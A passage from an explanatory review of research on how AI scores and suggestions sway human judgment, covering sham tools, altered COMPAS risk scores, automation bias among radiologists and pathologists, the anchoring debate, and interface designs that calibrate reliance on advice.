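Evaluations of new software often compare people who have the tool with people who don't. These groups differ both in the help they get from the software and in what they believe about it. Adding a third group that uses a sham version separates the two effects. Suppose people solve 60 puzzles out of 100 with no tool, 63 with a sham and 68 with the real one. The tool appears to add 8 puzzles, but 3 come from belief and 5 from what the tool does. Researchers rarely run this comparison. Kosch and colleagues searched a large library of computing research and found 27 papers that dealt with placebo effects in software. Only four of them compared a working system with a sham.

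Robin Welsch, who worked on both the puzzle and the letter experiments, says in the FCAI announcement that many studies may favour AI systems because participants believe the AI is helping them. The evidence for this is strongest for studies that rely on what users predict or say about their own performance. Belief changed measured performance by about 1 percent at most, so a tool that makes people 20 percent faster is probably helping. A gain of 2 or 3 percent over using no tool is much harder to attribute to the software.

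A sham AI tool has to be believable and inert, which is difficult for software that gives answers. A patient can't tell a sugar pill from a drug by looking at it, but the user of a translation program will soon notice if it doesn't translate. A chatbot that answers at random isn't inert, because people may follow its wrong answers and do worse than they would alone. The comparison would then overstate how much the real tool helps.

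For such tools, researchers can give two groups the same software and change only its description, for example by calling it an AI for one group and an ordinary program for the other. Any difference between the groups then comes from what people believe about the software. Measuring how much the software itself helps still requires a comparison with people working alone or with an existing tool.

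## Altered and wrong scores in courts and hospitals

Software used in courts and hospitals usually provides some information, so researchers can't easily replace it with a sham. Instead, they shift its real scores by a known amount or plant errors among correct suggestions. This makes the results relevant to practice, but makes it harder to say whether someone who followed a wrong score was being irrational.

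### Raised and lowered risk scores

Many state courts in the US consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, when they decide on bail, sentences and parole. The computer scientists Vaccaro and Waldo ran two experiments on how its scores affect people's predictions. In the first, 225 people recruited online read short profiles of 40 real defendants from Florida, which gave their age, sex, race, charge and criminal record. Participants rated each defendant's risk and predicted whether that person would commit another crime within two years. A third saw only the profiles, a third also saw the COMPAS scores, and a third also saw the scores along with a warning that some studies had questioned their fairness to minority offenders.

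COMPAS was right about 65 percent of the time. People without it were right 54.2 percent of the time, people with its score 51.0 percent, and people with the score and the warning 53.5 percent. The differences between the groups were not significant, so it looked as if people had ignored the scores.

In the second experiment, new participants rated the same 40 defendants, but one group saw every COMPAS score lowered by 3 points and the other saw every score raised by 3, within limits of 0 and 10. The average rating was 3.88 with lowered scores and 5.96 with raised scores. The original scores carried some information about the defendants, but the 3-point changes depended only on the participant's group. The gap between the groups therefore measures the effect of the uninformative part, as it did when Adomavicius and colleagues added a known error to predicted ratings of television shows.

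Vaccaro and Waldo report an average anchoring index of 0.57. This figure can't be checked from their averages alone, because the gap between the two versions of a score varied by defendant. The gap was 6 points for a defendant in the middle of the scale, which would give an index of 2.08/6, or 0.35. It was 3 points for a defendant with a score of 10, which would give 0.69. Either way, a large share of an error in the score carried over into people's ratings.

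It was reasonable for participants to give the scores a good deal of weight, because they had no way of knowing about the change and the real COMPAS was more accurate than unaided people in the first experiment. Oddly, seeing the real scores didn't make people more accurate. Vaccaro and Waldo suggest that people and COMPAS judge defendants in similar ways and so have little to add to each other, but someone who moves towards a more accurate source should still improve. People may have shifted their risk ratings without changing many of their yes-or-no predictions.

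The participants were not judges either. Vaccaro and Waldo expect judges to respond similarly, partly because judges who rolled loaded dice gave longer sentences after high rolls. They also cite an experiment by Northcraft and Neale (1987), in which a house's asking price influenced estate agents' valuations (anchoring index 0.41) about as much as business students' (0.48).

### Wrong categories in breast screening

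In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each mammogram, supposedly from an AI but chosen by the researchers. The suggestion was correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

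| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal. The inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the others to follow suggestions that were too high.

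The table compares mammograms with right and wrong AI suggestions. Nobody read the mammograms without AI, so we don't know how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got wrong on their own. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging lists the lack of unaided readings among the limitations that the researchers acknowledged.

The first 10 suggestions made it partly reasonable to rely on the rest. Suppose a radiologist starts with no idea how accurate the system is, so that any accuracy from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely. After 10 correct suggestions out of 10, the chance that the next one is correct is 11/12, or about 92 percent. Now suppose that this radiologist is right 80 percent of the time alone, that the two make their mistakes independently, and that they disagree about a mammogram. The odds that the system is the one that is right are

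(11/12) / (1/12) × 0.20 / 0.80 = 2.75

or about 73 percent, so the radiologist should follow it. But the system was right on only 70 percent of the remaining mammograms. At that accuracy the odds are 0.70/0.30 × 0.20/0.80, or about 0.58, and the radiologist should follow it only if the mammogram itself is unclear. The same behaviour is sensible given what the radiologists had seen and a mistake given what the researchers knew.

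This defence weakens as the errors accumulate. A suggestion that contradicts a mammogram you can read clearly is evidence against the system, just as a mood gauge that contradicts your mood is evidence against the gauge. The more experienced radiologists were surer of their own readings, so they had more chances to notice the errors, which may be why they followed fewer of the wrong suggestions.

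The radiologists did not simply copy the system either. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have got 70 percent of the last 40 mammograms right. If the percentages in the table apply to those 40, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62 percent right and the very experienced ones about 71 percent. The inexperienced group accepted most of the wrong suggestions but also rejected many correct ones.

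The experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in clinics. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the error rate was far higher than in systems that hospitals use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. In a large Swedish trial that the review also covers, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading.

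A similar experiment from Milan used less obvious errors. AuntMinnieEurope's news report *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Pesapane and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms after secretly moving 30 percent of a real AI's categories up or down by one. When radiologists saw the altered category before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1 percent). When they saw it after deciding, they changed their decision to match it in 61 of 180 cases (33.9 percent). The small difference suggests that the category did not work mainly as a starting point, because radiologists who had already decided should then have been much harder to sway.

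Software can also mislead readers when it fails to flag a cancer. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, on mammograms where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it. They also looked at these mammograms less when they had the AI. The researchers deliberately included far more AI errors than a reader would meet in ordinary screening.

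### Real software and its real mistakes

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used real software errors rather than invented ones. They came from a commercial program that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, with and without the program's marks, at least four weeks apart. In 10 of the scans, the program had marked at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in an artery. Beforehand, the radiologists saw five examples in which the program's marks were correct.

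The researchers counted how often radiologists correctly rated an aneurysm as "certainly absent" for these harmless features. Each group of three radiologists gave 30 ratings with the marks and 30 without.

| Radiologists | Without the marks | With the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

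Only the change among the inexperienced radiologists was significant. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these features instead of 9. But the program helped them find real aneurysms, raising their sensitivity from 69 to 100 percent. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81 to 66 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Across all nine radiologists, sensitivity rose from 88 to 97 percent, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared stayed at 79 percent, and reading a scan took about a quarter less time.

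A mark from this program is evidence of an aneurysm, because the program finds most aneurysms and marks only some harmless features. A beginner who moves from "certainly absent" to "likely absent" after seeing a mark has responded sensibly, even if the mark turns out to be wrong. How strongly a mark suggests an aneurysm depends on how common aneurysms are among the people scanned. At least half of the study's scans contained an aneurysm, whereas only about 2 percent of people have one. A radiologist who learned to trust the marks on these scans would therefore trust them too much in a clinic that scans mostly healthy people.

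In the pathology study, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and then to do it again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working model whose estimates were accurate for about half the images and substantially wrong for the rest.

A percentage above 25 is high enough for a common DNA test, and that line matters for treatment, so the researchers counted an answer as correct if it was on the right side of 25. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of the line. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and overturned a correct answer in 38 (about 7 percent of all estimates). The AI still reduced the average distance from the true percentage, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from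 15.3 to 12.2 points with it.

Time pressure didn't make these harmful switches more frequent. There were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. But the resulting estimates were off by 27.8 points on average with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it.

Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a model that predicts the final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The expert's estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44, which the researchers interpret as moderate anchoring. With the countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

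The 0.44 is hard to interpret because nobody estimated twice without the AI, so we can't tell how many of the 38 harmful switches were ordinary inconsistency. The experts also looked at the tissue again. If the AI was partly right about an image, a careful second look would have moved them toward its estimate even if they hadn't seen it. More importantly, 0.44 is close to 0.5, the weight an equally good adviser's estimate should get, so on average these experts may have used the advice about as much as they should have. Their problem was that they could not reliably tell the AI's good estimates from its bad ones.

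### Decisions that change without beliefs

Some people follow a wrong score without believing it. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up anything the program marked, even when they doubted there was an aneurysm, because of the legal risk of ignoring it. Another said referring doctors also become uneasy about such marks, so a radiologist who disagrees with one has to justify the disagreement.

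*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, found a similar gap. Wrong AI risk estimates did not significantly reduce the accuracy of the trainees' BI-RADS categories, but they clearly worsened decisions about treatment and follow-up. Even when trainees had identified the correct category, they changed the patient's management to match the wrong estimate 19.4 percent of the time. They chose the wrong category but the right management in 4.3 percent of evaluations. The researchers interpret this as trainees handing over responsibility for the decision. If so, the wrong estimates didn't distort what the trainees saw, and a study that measured only their categories would have missed most of the harm.

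### Is following advice anchoring?

Several of these studies describe what they found as anchoring. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, make the case for the label most explicitly, with a mathematical model. They treat a decision-maker as combining three things, each with an exponent:

odds of an answer = (ratio from the case itself)^α × (ratio from the AI's prediction)^β × (prior odds)^γ

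Each ratio is a likelihood ratio. If all three exponents are 1, the formula is Bayes' theorem. Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring bias as a β above 1, meaning that the AI's prediction counts for more than it should. They argue that people with a higher β agree with the AI more often, so they measure the bias by the rate of agreement.

In their first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass or fail a class from 10 facts, such as past failures and weekly hours of study. The researchers told them that the AI was 85 percent accurate and chose the 15 training examples to match that figure. Its real accuracy on new students was 66.5 percent. The participants then made 36 predictions while seeing the AI's answers. The researchers reversed the AI's answer for eight students it had predicted correctly, so only 58.3 percent of the answers shown were correct.

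Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. They rejected the reversed answers 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. The estimated increase was 1 percentage point per second, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. They rejected about 10 percent of the other answers at every time limit. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that time helps people to adjust away from an anchor, as the insufficient adjustment explanation predicts. The evidence is limited, because each person saw only two reversed answers at each time limit.

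In the second experiment, 479 people predicted the results of 40 students. The AI had only seven of the 10 facts that people saw. Some people had extra time when the AI's confidence was low, and some of them also saw a label marking its confidence as low or high.

| Group | Seconds per student | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
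| AI | 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI | 10 or 25, at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI | 25 if the AI was unsure, otherwise 10 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, with its confidence shown | 25 if the AI was unsure, otherwise 10 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

This time, people who had 25 seconds for the AI's unsure answers rejected the wrong ones about as rarely as people who had 18. Those with 25 seconds rejected more wrong answers only when they could also see that the AI was unsure, although the design can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the extra time. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group, and the AI alone was right 60 percent of the time.

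In the blog post *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) objects to that label. The participants had been told that the AI was 85 percent accurate and had then watched it perform at that level. To match the people without an AI on cases the AI got wrong, they would have had to ignore it completely, which would have been unreasonable given what they knew. Collins argues that an AI's prediction, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, is information, and that using information is not a bias just because it sometimes leads to a worse decision. He also points out that the groups with an AI did much better than the group without one when the AI was right. Whatever made people follow fewer wrong answers also made them follow fewer right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

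The model that Rastogi and colleagues use supports him. Suppose the prior odds are even, the student's record favours a pass by 3 to 1, and an AI that is 85 percent accurate predicts a fail. The AI's likelihood ratio is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. For an unbiased person (β = 1), the odds of a fail are then 5.7/3, or about 1.9, so they should agree with the AI. If they knew that the AI was right only 58.3 percent of the time, its likelihood ratio would be 1.4 and the odds of a fail would be 0.47, so they should disagree. The rate of agreement therefore rises with the accuracy that people believe the AI has, as well as with β. Bias changes the decision only when the record is somewhat stronger. If the record favoured a pass by 8 to 1, an unbiased person would reject the advice of the 85 percent accurate AI, while someone with a β of 1.5 would accept it.

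The effect of time has a similar alternative explanation. In 10 seconds, a person may take in only three or four of the facts about a student, and so has little reason to overrule an AI that seems to be right 85 percent of the time. In 25 seconds, they can read all the facts, which may then outweigh the prediction. As Collins says, adjusting away from an anchor is a different process from deferring to the AI until you see a clear reason not to, and we can't distinguish the two by the rate of disagreement.

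Collins thinks that people rely on algorithms too little more often than too much. He cites a 2024 analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. But his objection doesn't show that the participants were unbiased, because someone with good reason to give the AI's prediction a lot of weight may still give it too much. The experiment can't rule this out, because it doesn't measure how much weight was right for each person.

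### Separating reliance from anchoring

A study that counts how often people follow wrong advice includes only cases in which following it was a mistake. To find out whether following it was also unreasonable, researchers need to know how much weight the advice deserved, given what the person knew.

The simplest way to test for anchoring is to use a score that people know deserves no weight. For example, radiologists could draw a BI-RADS category from a shuffled pack of cards and say whether the right category is higher or lower before giving their own. If they trusted the shuffle and their ratings still moved towards the category they drew, that would be anchoring in the strict sense, because they couldn't be relying on the card as useful advice. None of the hospital studies above includes a condition like this.

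Researchers can also add a random component to a real score, as Vaccaro and Waldo did with COMPAS. The resulting shift in people's judgments shows how much the score influences them, separately from any agreement that arises because both are partly right. But it doesn't show whether that influence is too large unless people know about the random component. If they do, they should give the score less weight, and the formula for the weight of a hint shows how much less. Suppose a person's own risk ratings and the real scores both have a typical error of 3 points. The score should get a weight of 9/(9 + 9), or 0.5. Adding or subtracting 3 points at random doubles the score's squared error to 18, so the weight should fall to 9/(9 + 18), or about 0.33. People who knew this and still gave the score a weight of 0.5 would be relying on it too much.

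Sánchez describes an experiment that tested whether people defer to machines in particular. Physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases, which suggests that they were responding to advice in general. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI worked through six cases. Those who received suggestions with serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. Errors can therefore mislead even trained users, but neither experiment shows whether the physicians gave the advice more weight than it seemed to deserve.

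### Reviewers and their own first scores

Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, found a way to know what people's judgments should have been. At many computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and may then change their score. They rarely do, and authors often suspect that reviewers stick to their first score. This score is an anchor that reviewers produced themselves, and it can be out of date without being random.

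The researchers recruited 108 people who had or were studying for a PhD and asked each to review the same invented paper. Half saw its main result as an animated chart, in which the paper's method clearly improved on the starting point. The others saw the chart stuck on its first frame, which showed almost no improvement. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, showed them the working animation and invited them to revise. The authors hadn't caused the fault, so reviewers had no reason to hold it against the paper. If their first scores did not influence them, their revised scores should match those of the people who saw the working chart from the start.

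| Average score | First score, frozen chart | Revised score | Working chart from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, 1 to 10 | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evidence for the conclusions, 1 to 4 | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores were not significantly lower than those of the reviewers who had seen the working chart all along (p = 0.61 for both). The reviewers apparently discarded most of a judgment once they knew its basis was faulty, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any number seen first strongly influences later judgments.

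The test could have missed a modest effect, however. The frozen chart initially lowered overall scores by only about half a point, and reviewers made up about three quarters of that when they revised, so a small effect may remain. Of the 54 reviewers who saw the frozen chart, 39 kept their overall score. The researchers had also planned to compare average overall scores, but they switched to a test based on the ranking of scores and added the test for evidence. In a comparison they call exploratory, reviewers who lacked confidence in their own review gave revised scores averaging 5.62, against 6.15 for similar reviewers who had seen the working chart from the start. Each group had only 13 people, so the gap may well be due to chance.

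## Designing tools that do not distort judgment

A tool's owner can measure how strongly its scores influence people by adding a small random amount to each score and checking how much decisions change with it. Vaccaro and Waldo did something similar with COMPAS, but they moved the scores by 3 points on a 10-point scale, which would be a large error to introduce into real decisions. A smaller change barely affects a score's accuracy, so the owner can run the test on a tool already in use and compare the weight people give the scores with the weight they should give them.

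### A test with a small random error

Suppose an insurer's software predicts the cost of car repairs, and adjusters see the prediction before they enter their own estimate. For each of 2,000 claims, the insurer tosses a virtual coin and shows a prediction that is either £100 higher or £100 lower than the software's real one. Chance aside, the two groups of claims differ only in the £200 gap between the altered predictions. If the adjusters' estimates average £120 more in the raised group, then

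observed weight = 120 / 200 = 0.6

Repair costs vary a lot, so this figure could be mostly noise. If the estimates have a standard deviation of £800, the 95 percent confidence interval for the weight runs from about 0.25 to 0.95. The insurer can narrow the interval by subtracting the software's original prediction from each estimate before averaging, as Adomavicius and colleagues did when they measured rating drift. If the differences have a standard deviation of £200, the interval shrinks to about 0.51 to 0.69.

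A weight of 0.6 isn't necessarily too high. Adjusters can't see which part of the prediction is random, so they should give the extra £100 the same weight as the rest. The measure of distortion is therefore

distortion = observed weight − warranted weight

where the warranted weight is the one that would make the final estimates as accurate as possible. If the adjusters and the software make their mistakes independently, the formula for the weight of a hint gives the answer. Suppose the adjusters are typically off by £300 without the software, and the software is typically off by £400. The random £100 raises the software's squared error from 160,000 to 170,000, so

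warranted weight = 90,000 / (90,000 + 170,000) = 0.35

and the distortion is 0.25.

| Weight on the prediction | Typical error of the final estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | £300 |
| 0.1 | £273 |
| 0.35 | £243 |
| 0.6 | £275 |
| 1 | £412 |

The software could reduce the adjusters' error by £57, but the reduction is only £25 because they rely on the software too much. Adjusters who gave it too little weight, 0.1, would do about as badly, with a distortion of −0.25. A remedy that makes people follow a score less therefore helps only if they were following it too much.

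The warranted weight falls if people and software tend to make the same mistakes, because the software then adds less information. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the weight would be about 0.21. To avoid guessing the correlation, the insurer can collect unaided estimates for some claims, wait for the real costs, and calculate which weight would have worked best.

The warranted weight for a score with no validity is zero. Suppose a bug shows each adjuster the prediction for a different claim, typically £800 away from their own estimate. If they still give it a weight of 0.6, the whole weight is distortion, and their typical error rises from £300 to about £566.

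The test puts deliberate errors into real decisions. An insurer may accept an error of £100 on a repair, but a hospital or court should run the test on past cases. The insurer can also tell adjusters that predictions include a random error of £100. This lowers the weight they should give the predictions only from 0.36 to 0.35, so they have little reason to behave differently. The test works less well for yes-or-no decisions, because a small change in the prediction can flip only the close ones. The tool's owner then needs many more cases to detect an effect.

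### Hiding a score or showing it later

Nobody knows how much weight a new score deserves until someone has compared it with real outcomes. The tool's owner can do this by storing the scores without showing them to decision-makers or the people being scored. Hidden scores can't become self-fulfilling, as the lender's coin-toss labels did, and worthless ones won't distort anyone's judgment. The drawback is that, during the test, people go without a score that might have helped them.

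In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured how hiding AI estimates affects accuracy in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true, sometimes after seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the probability. When people had to judge every statement, hiding the estimates made them significantly less accurate. But when the software decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, hiding the estimates for the rest barely reduced accuracy, since an estimate near 50 percent adds little to a person's own judgment.

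The participants also gave the AI too little weight. Its estimates were calibrated, so about 95 percent of the statements it rated 95 percent likely to be true were true. Anyone who followed the confident estimates would have done better than the participants. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the underweighting almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own judgment, not to distrust of the AI. A tool designed to make these people more sceptical of the AI would have made them less accurate.

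Asking for the user's judgment before showing the score is a milder remedy. *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) cites Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's finding that asking first reduced over-reliance on an AI, and Green and Chen's finding that it made predictions more accurate. But the radiologists in Milan followed altered categories almost as often when they saw them after deciding as when they saw them before, and the students in Göttingen moved towards useless advice even after making their own estimates.

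Fogliato and colleagues had 493 people predict whether defendants would be rearrested, first alone and then with an algorithm's estimate. Everyone worked in this order, so the experiment can't show whether answering alone first helped. The researchers arranged for the algorithm to agree with some people's first answers on most of the hard cases and with others' on very few. People whose answers matched the algorithm's more often became more confident, but only if they never learned the real outcomes. When a tool asks for users' answers first, they can see whether it agrees with them, and they may take agreement as a sign that they are right.

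Asking first also takes time, but it gives the owner a record of unaided judgments, which the insurer needs to calculate the warranted weight.

Designers can decide whether people read an AI-written summary before or after the evidence. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 278 people who were choosing products, such as a camera or a dog leash, for a friend. After reading a product description, half saw an AI summary of customer reviews and then four reviews, and the others saw the reviews first. The researchers had rewritten real Amazon summaries to be either positive or negative, and paired them with either positive or negative reviews. Participants rated each product on a 5-point scale at every stage.

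The summary moved ratings about 0.89 points in its own direction when it came before the reviews and about 0.39 points when it came after. The reviews were about equally influential in either position, which fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' description of the result as anchoring on whatever people see first. A simpler reading is that people prefer reviews and use the summary mostly when they have nothing better.

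Whether the summary should come last depends on how good it is. The summaries in the experiment were unusually one-sided and often contradicted the reviews beside them. A fair summary of 2,000 reviews gives a buyer more information than any four of those reviews, so a design that halves its influence could leave people worse informed. But if the summary comes first, many people may read nothing else, since other research has found that people click on fewer links when they see a summary.

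### Changing what the tool displays

A tool can also give reasons for and against each option without recommending one. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed this under the name "evaluative AI", reasoning that people would think through the evidence instead of accepting or rejecting a verdict. Le and colleagues (2024) found that people using it made better decisions about house prices and took no longer.

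In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. Some got no help. Others got an AI's probability, evidence for and against the person earning that much, or both, and a further group could click to see the evidence. The evidence didn't significantly improve estimates, and people engaged with it only superficially.

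Participants in Le's study made 12 judgments, each based on six facts, and saw some of the evidence automatically. Those in Kornowicz's study made only four judgments and got no feedback until the end, so they had little chance to learn how to use the evidence.

Even if people used the evidence well, it would come from the same model as the verdict. Kornowicz produced the evidence with SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction into contributions from each fact. If a model has no validity, its list of pros and cons is as uninformative as its score, and may be more persuasive.

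Tools that ask questions instead of giving answers have also had mixed results. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a trial by the Behavioural Insights Team, 3,793 adults in the UK and the US worked through short scenarios. One group had no AI, one could consult a chatbot based on Gemini Flash 2.5, and one had to message the chatbot before answering. A fourth group also had to message it, but the researchers had instructed the chatbot to encourage reflection and not give answers.

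In one scenario, people had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then heard that a better room was free. Those who had already paid $300 were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel than those who had paid a $30 deposit, although the money already spent should have made no difference. Among people who had to consult the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 16 points. The reflective chatbot didn't reduce the gap significantly.

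The ordinary chatbot's advice was not always good. In a scenario about magazine subscriptions, it identified one option as a decoy meant only to make a more expensive option look attractive, but still recommended the expensive option. The decoy influenced people who had to consult AI but not people without it.

People who had to use a chatbot spent almost 10 minutes on the survey, compared with 6 minutes for those without one. Ninety-four percent of people without AI finished, compared with 70 percent with the ordinary chatbot and 65 percent with the reflective one. This makes the groups harder to compare, because the people who stayed may have been more patient or more comfortable with AI.

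Designers can also make the score itself less precise. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues ran a version of the random-error test on seven displays. They predicted how each person would rate jokes, then raised or lowered each prediction by one star before showing it beside the joke. The observed weight is the gap in ratings between raised and lowered predictions, divided by the two-star difference between those predictions.

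| Display | Gap in ratings, in stars | Observed weight |
|---|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Vague number | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Stars | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Two-way verdict | 0.45 | 0.22 |

Someone who has just read a joke knows how funny they found it, so they should give a displayed score almost no weight, but no display reduced its influence that far. Making the score vaguer made almost no difference. Graphics distorted judgments less than numbers did, and the two-way verdict had the smallest effect. That may be because a one-star change often leaves a two-way verdict unchanged, in which case people didn't see the error rather than resisting it.

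In a second experiment, Adomavicius and colleagues varied both how the prediction appeared and how people gave their own rating. The gap was 0.70 to 0.79 stars when the two formats matched, and 0.49 to 0.55 when one was a number and the other a graphic. Whether the prediction was a number or a graphic no longer mattered. Asking for an answer in a different format from the score takes little effort and seems to remove up to a third of the effect. People may find a number easiest to copy onto its own scale.

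Tools can show ranked lists without scores, and the lists of this kind that Adomavicius and colleagues tested had no detectable effect on ratings. But a list still directs attention, and in the backpack study, random recommendations influenced people's choices without any score.

Less precise scores also carry less information, though the loss can be small. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that three levels, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", worked about as well as exact probabilities when people judged every statement. Participants saw the levels as probabilities, so the experiment did not test whether words or colours work better than numbers.

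### Feedback, warnings and corrections

People can learn how much weight a score deserves if they find out what happened. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reexamined the analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which people working with AI usually did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. By their count, only 10 of the 74 studies told any participants the right answers. Compared with the better of the two alone, people with AI did about 0.17 standard deviations worse in studies without this feedback and about 0.12 better in studies with it, though neither figure clearly differs from zero.

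The contrast was larger when the AI gave explanations. Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss of 0.31 standard deviations, and explanations with feedback with an uncertain gain of 0.30. Perhaps people can't tell a good explanation from a bad one until they see which ones led to correct answers. But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks.

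Feedback is often unavailable or misleading. A bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. If a score is self-fulfilling, the outcomes will confirm it. People may also read too much into a single outcome. In another of BIT's scenarios, a very accurate app shows that drivers to the airport arrive late 11 percent of the time by one route and 15 percent by another. Participants imagined taking the better route. Those told that they got stuck and the passenger missed the flight were 32 percentage points more likely to choose the worse route next time than those told that the journey went well. One delay is almost no evidence against the app's figures. A tool that reports its record over hundreds of cases would give people more reliable evidence than its latest mistake does.

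Telling people how accurate a score is takes less time than letting them find out, but the figure has to hold for the cases they are judging. Participants who believed the accuracy figure from Rastogi and colleagues would have followed the AI too often. A general warning is even less useful, because people can't tell from it how much less weight to give the score. Neither the warning about COMPAS nor the one in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* had a clear effect.

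The BIT trial tested a stronger disclaimer. Participants judged whether more or fewer than either 100 or 50,000 babies are born in the US each day, and were told, "Please note this number was generated at random." Among people without AI, the median estimate was about 24,000 higher after the high number than after the low one, an anchoring index of 0.48. The note can't have persuaded everyone to ignore the number, but participants had only the researchers' word that it was random, and 100 and 50,000 don't look like random draws. Among people who had to consult the chatbot, the difference was only 2,000. The chatbot could presumably give a good estimate of the true figure, about 9,900, so people no longer needed the number in the question. Uneven dropout probably doesn't explain so large a gap between the two groups.

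People can also distrust a source and still underestimate its influence. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the AI summary moved people more than the reviews did in about 28 percent of cases, but people ranked it as more helpful in only 16 percent. A warning not to trust AI summaries would have repeated what most of them already thought. Showing people how far their answer moved after they saw the summary might help more.

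Correcting judgments afterwards avoids changing the tool at all. If everyone moved 0.35 of the way towards a displayed prediction, the owner could reverse the effect with

rating without the prediction = (rating given − 0.35 × prediction) / 0.65

If a correction assumes that people move 0.35 of the way from their own opinion toward a prediction, someone who saw a prediction of 4 stars and gave 3.35 would get a corrected rating of 3. But the size of the shift differs between people. If this person had ignored the prediction, 3.35 was their real opinion, and the corrected rating would be 0.35 stars too low. If they had moved 0.7 of the way, their real opinion was about 1.8 stars, and the corrected rating would be about 1.2 stars too high. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) reports that correcting ratings by algorithm was "very problematic", most likely for this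 reason. It recommends preventing the shift when people give their ratings, for example by hiding the prediction until they have answered.

### Deliberate placebos

All these remedies are based on the assumption that an empty score is a fault, but a false belief might sometimes help the person who holds it. A wristband that taps out a slow false pulse can calm someone before an exam, and a control that does nothing may make its user feel more in charge. A deliberate placebo is easiest to justify when the belief affects only the user's own feelings or performance, no other decision depends on it, and the user would be glad of the placebo after finding out.

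Few products clearly meet these conditions. A false report of good sleep could stop someone with a sleep disorder from seeing a doctor, and a false slow pulse could hide a real fast one. The benefits are also smaller than they first appeared. The useless feed slider did little in later experiments, and the false REM scores seem to have hurt the students who got a low figure without helping those who got a high one. If so, the REM result is a stronger reason to avoid giving people false low scores than to deceive them with high ones.

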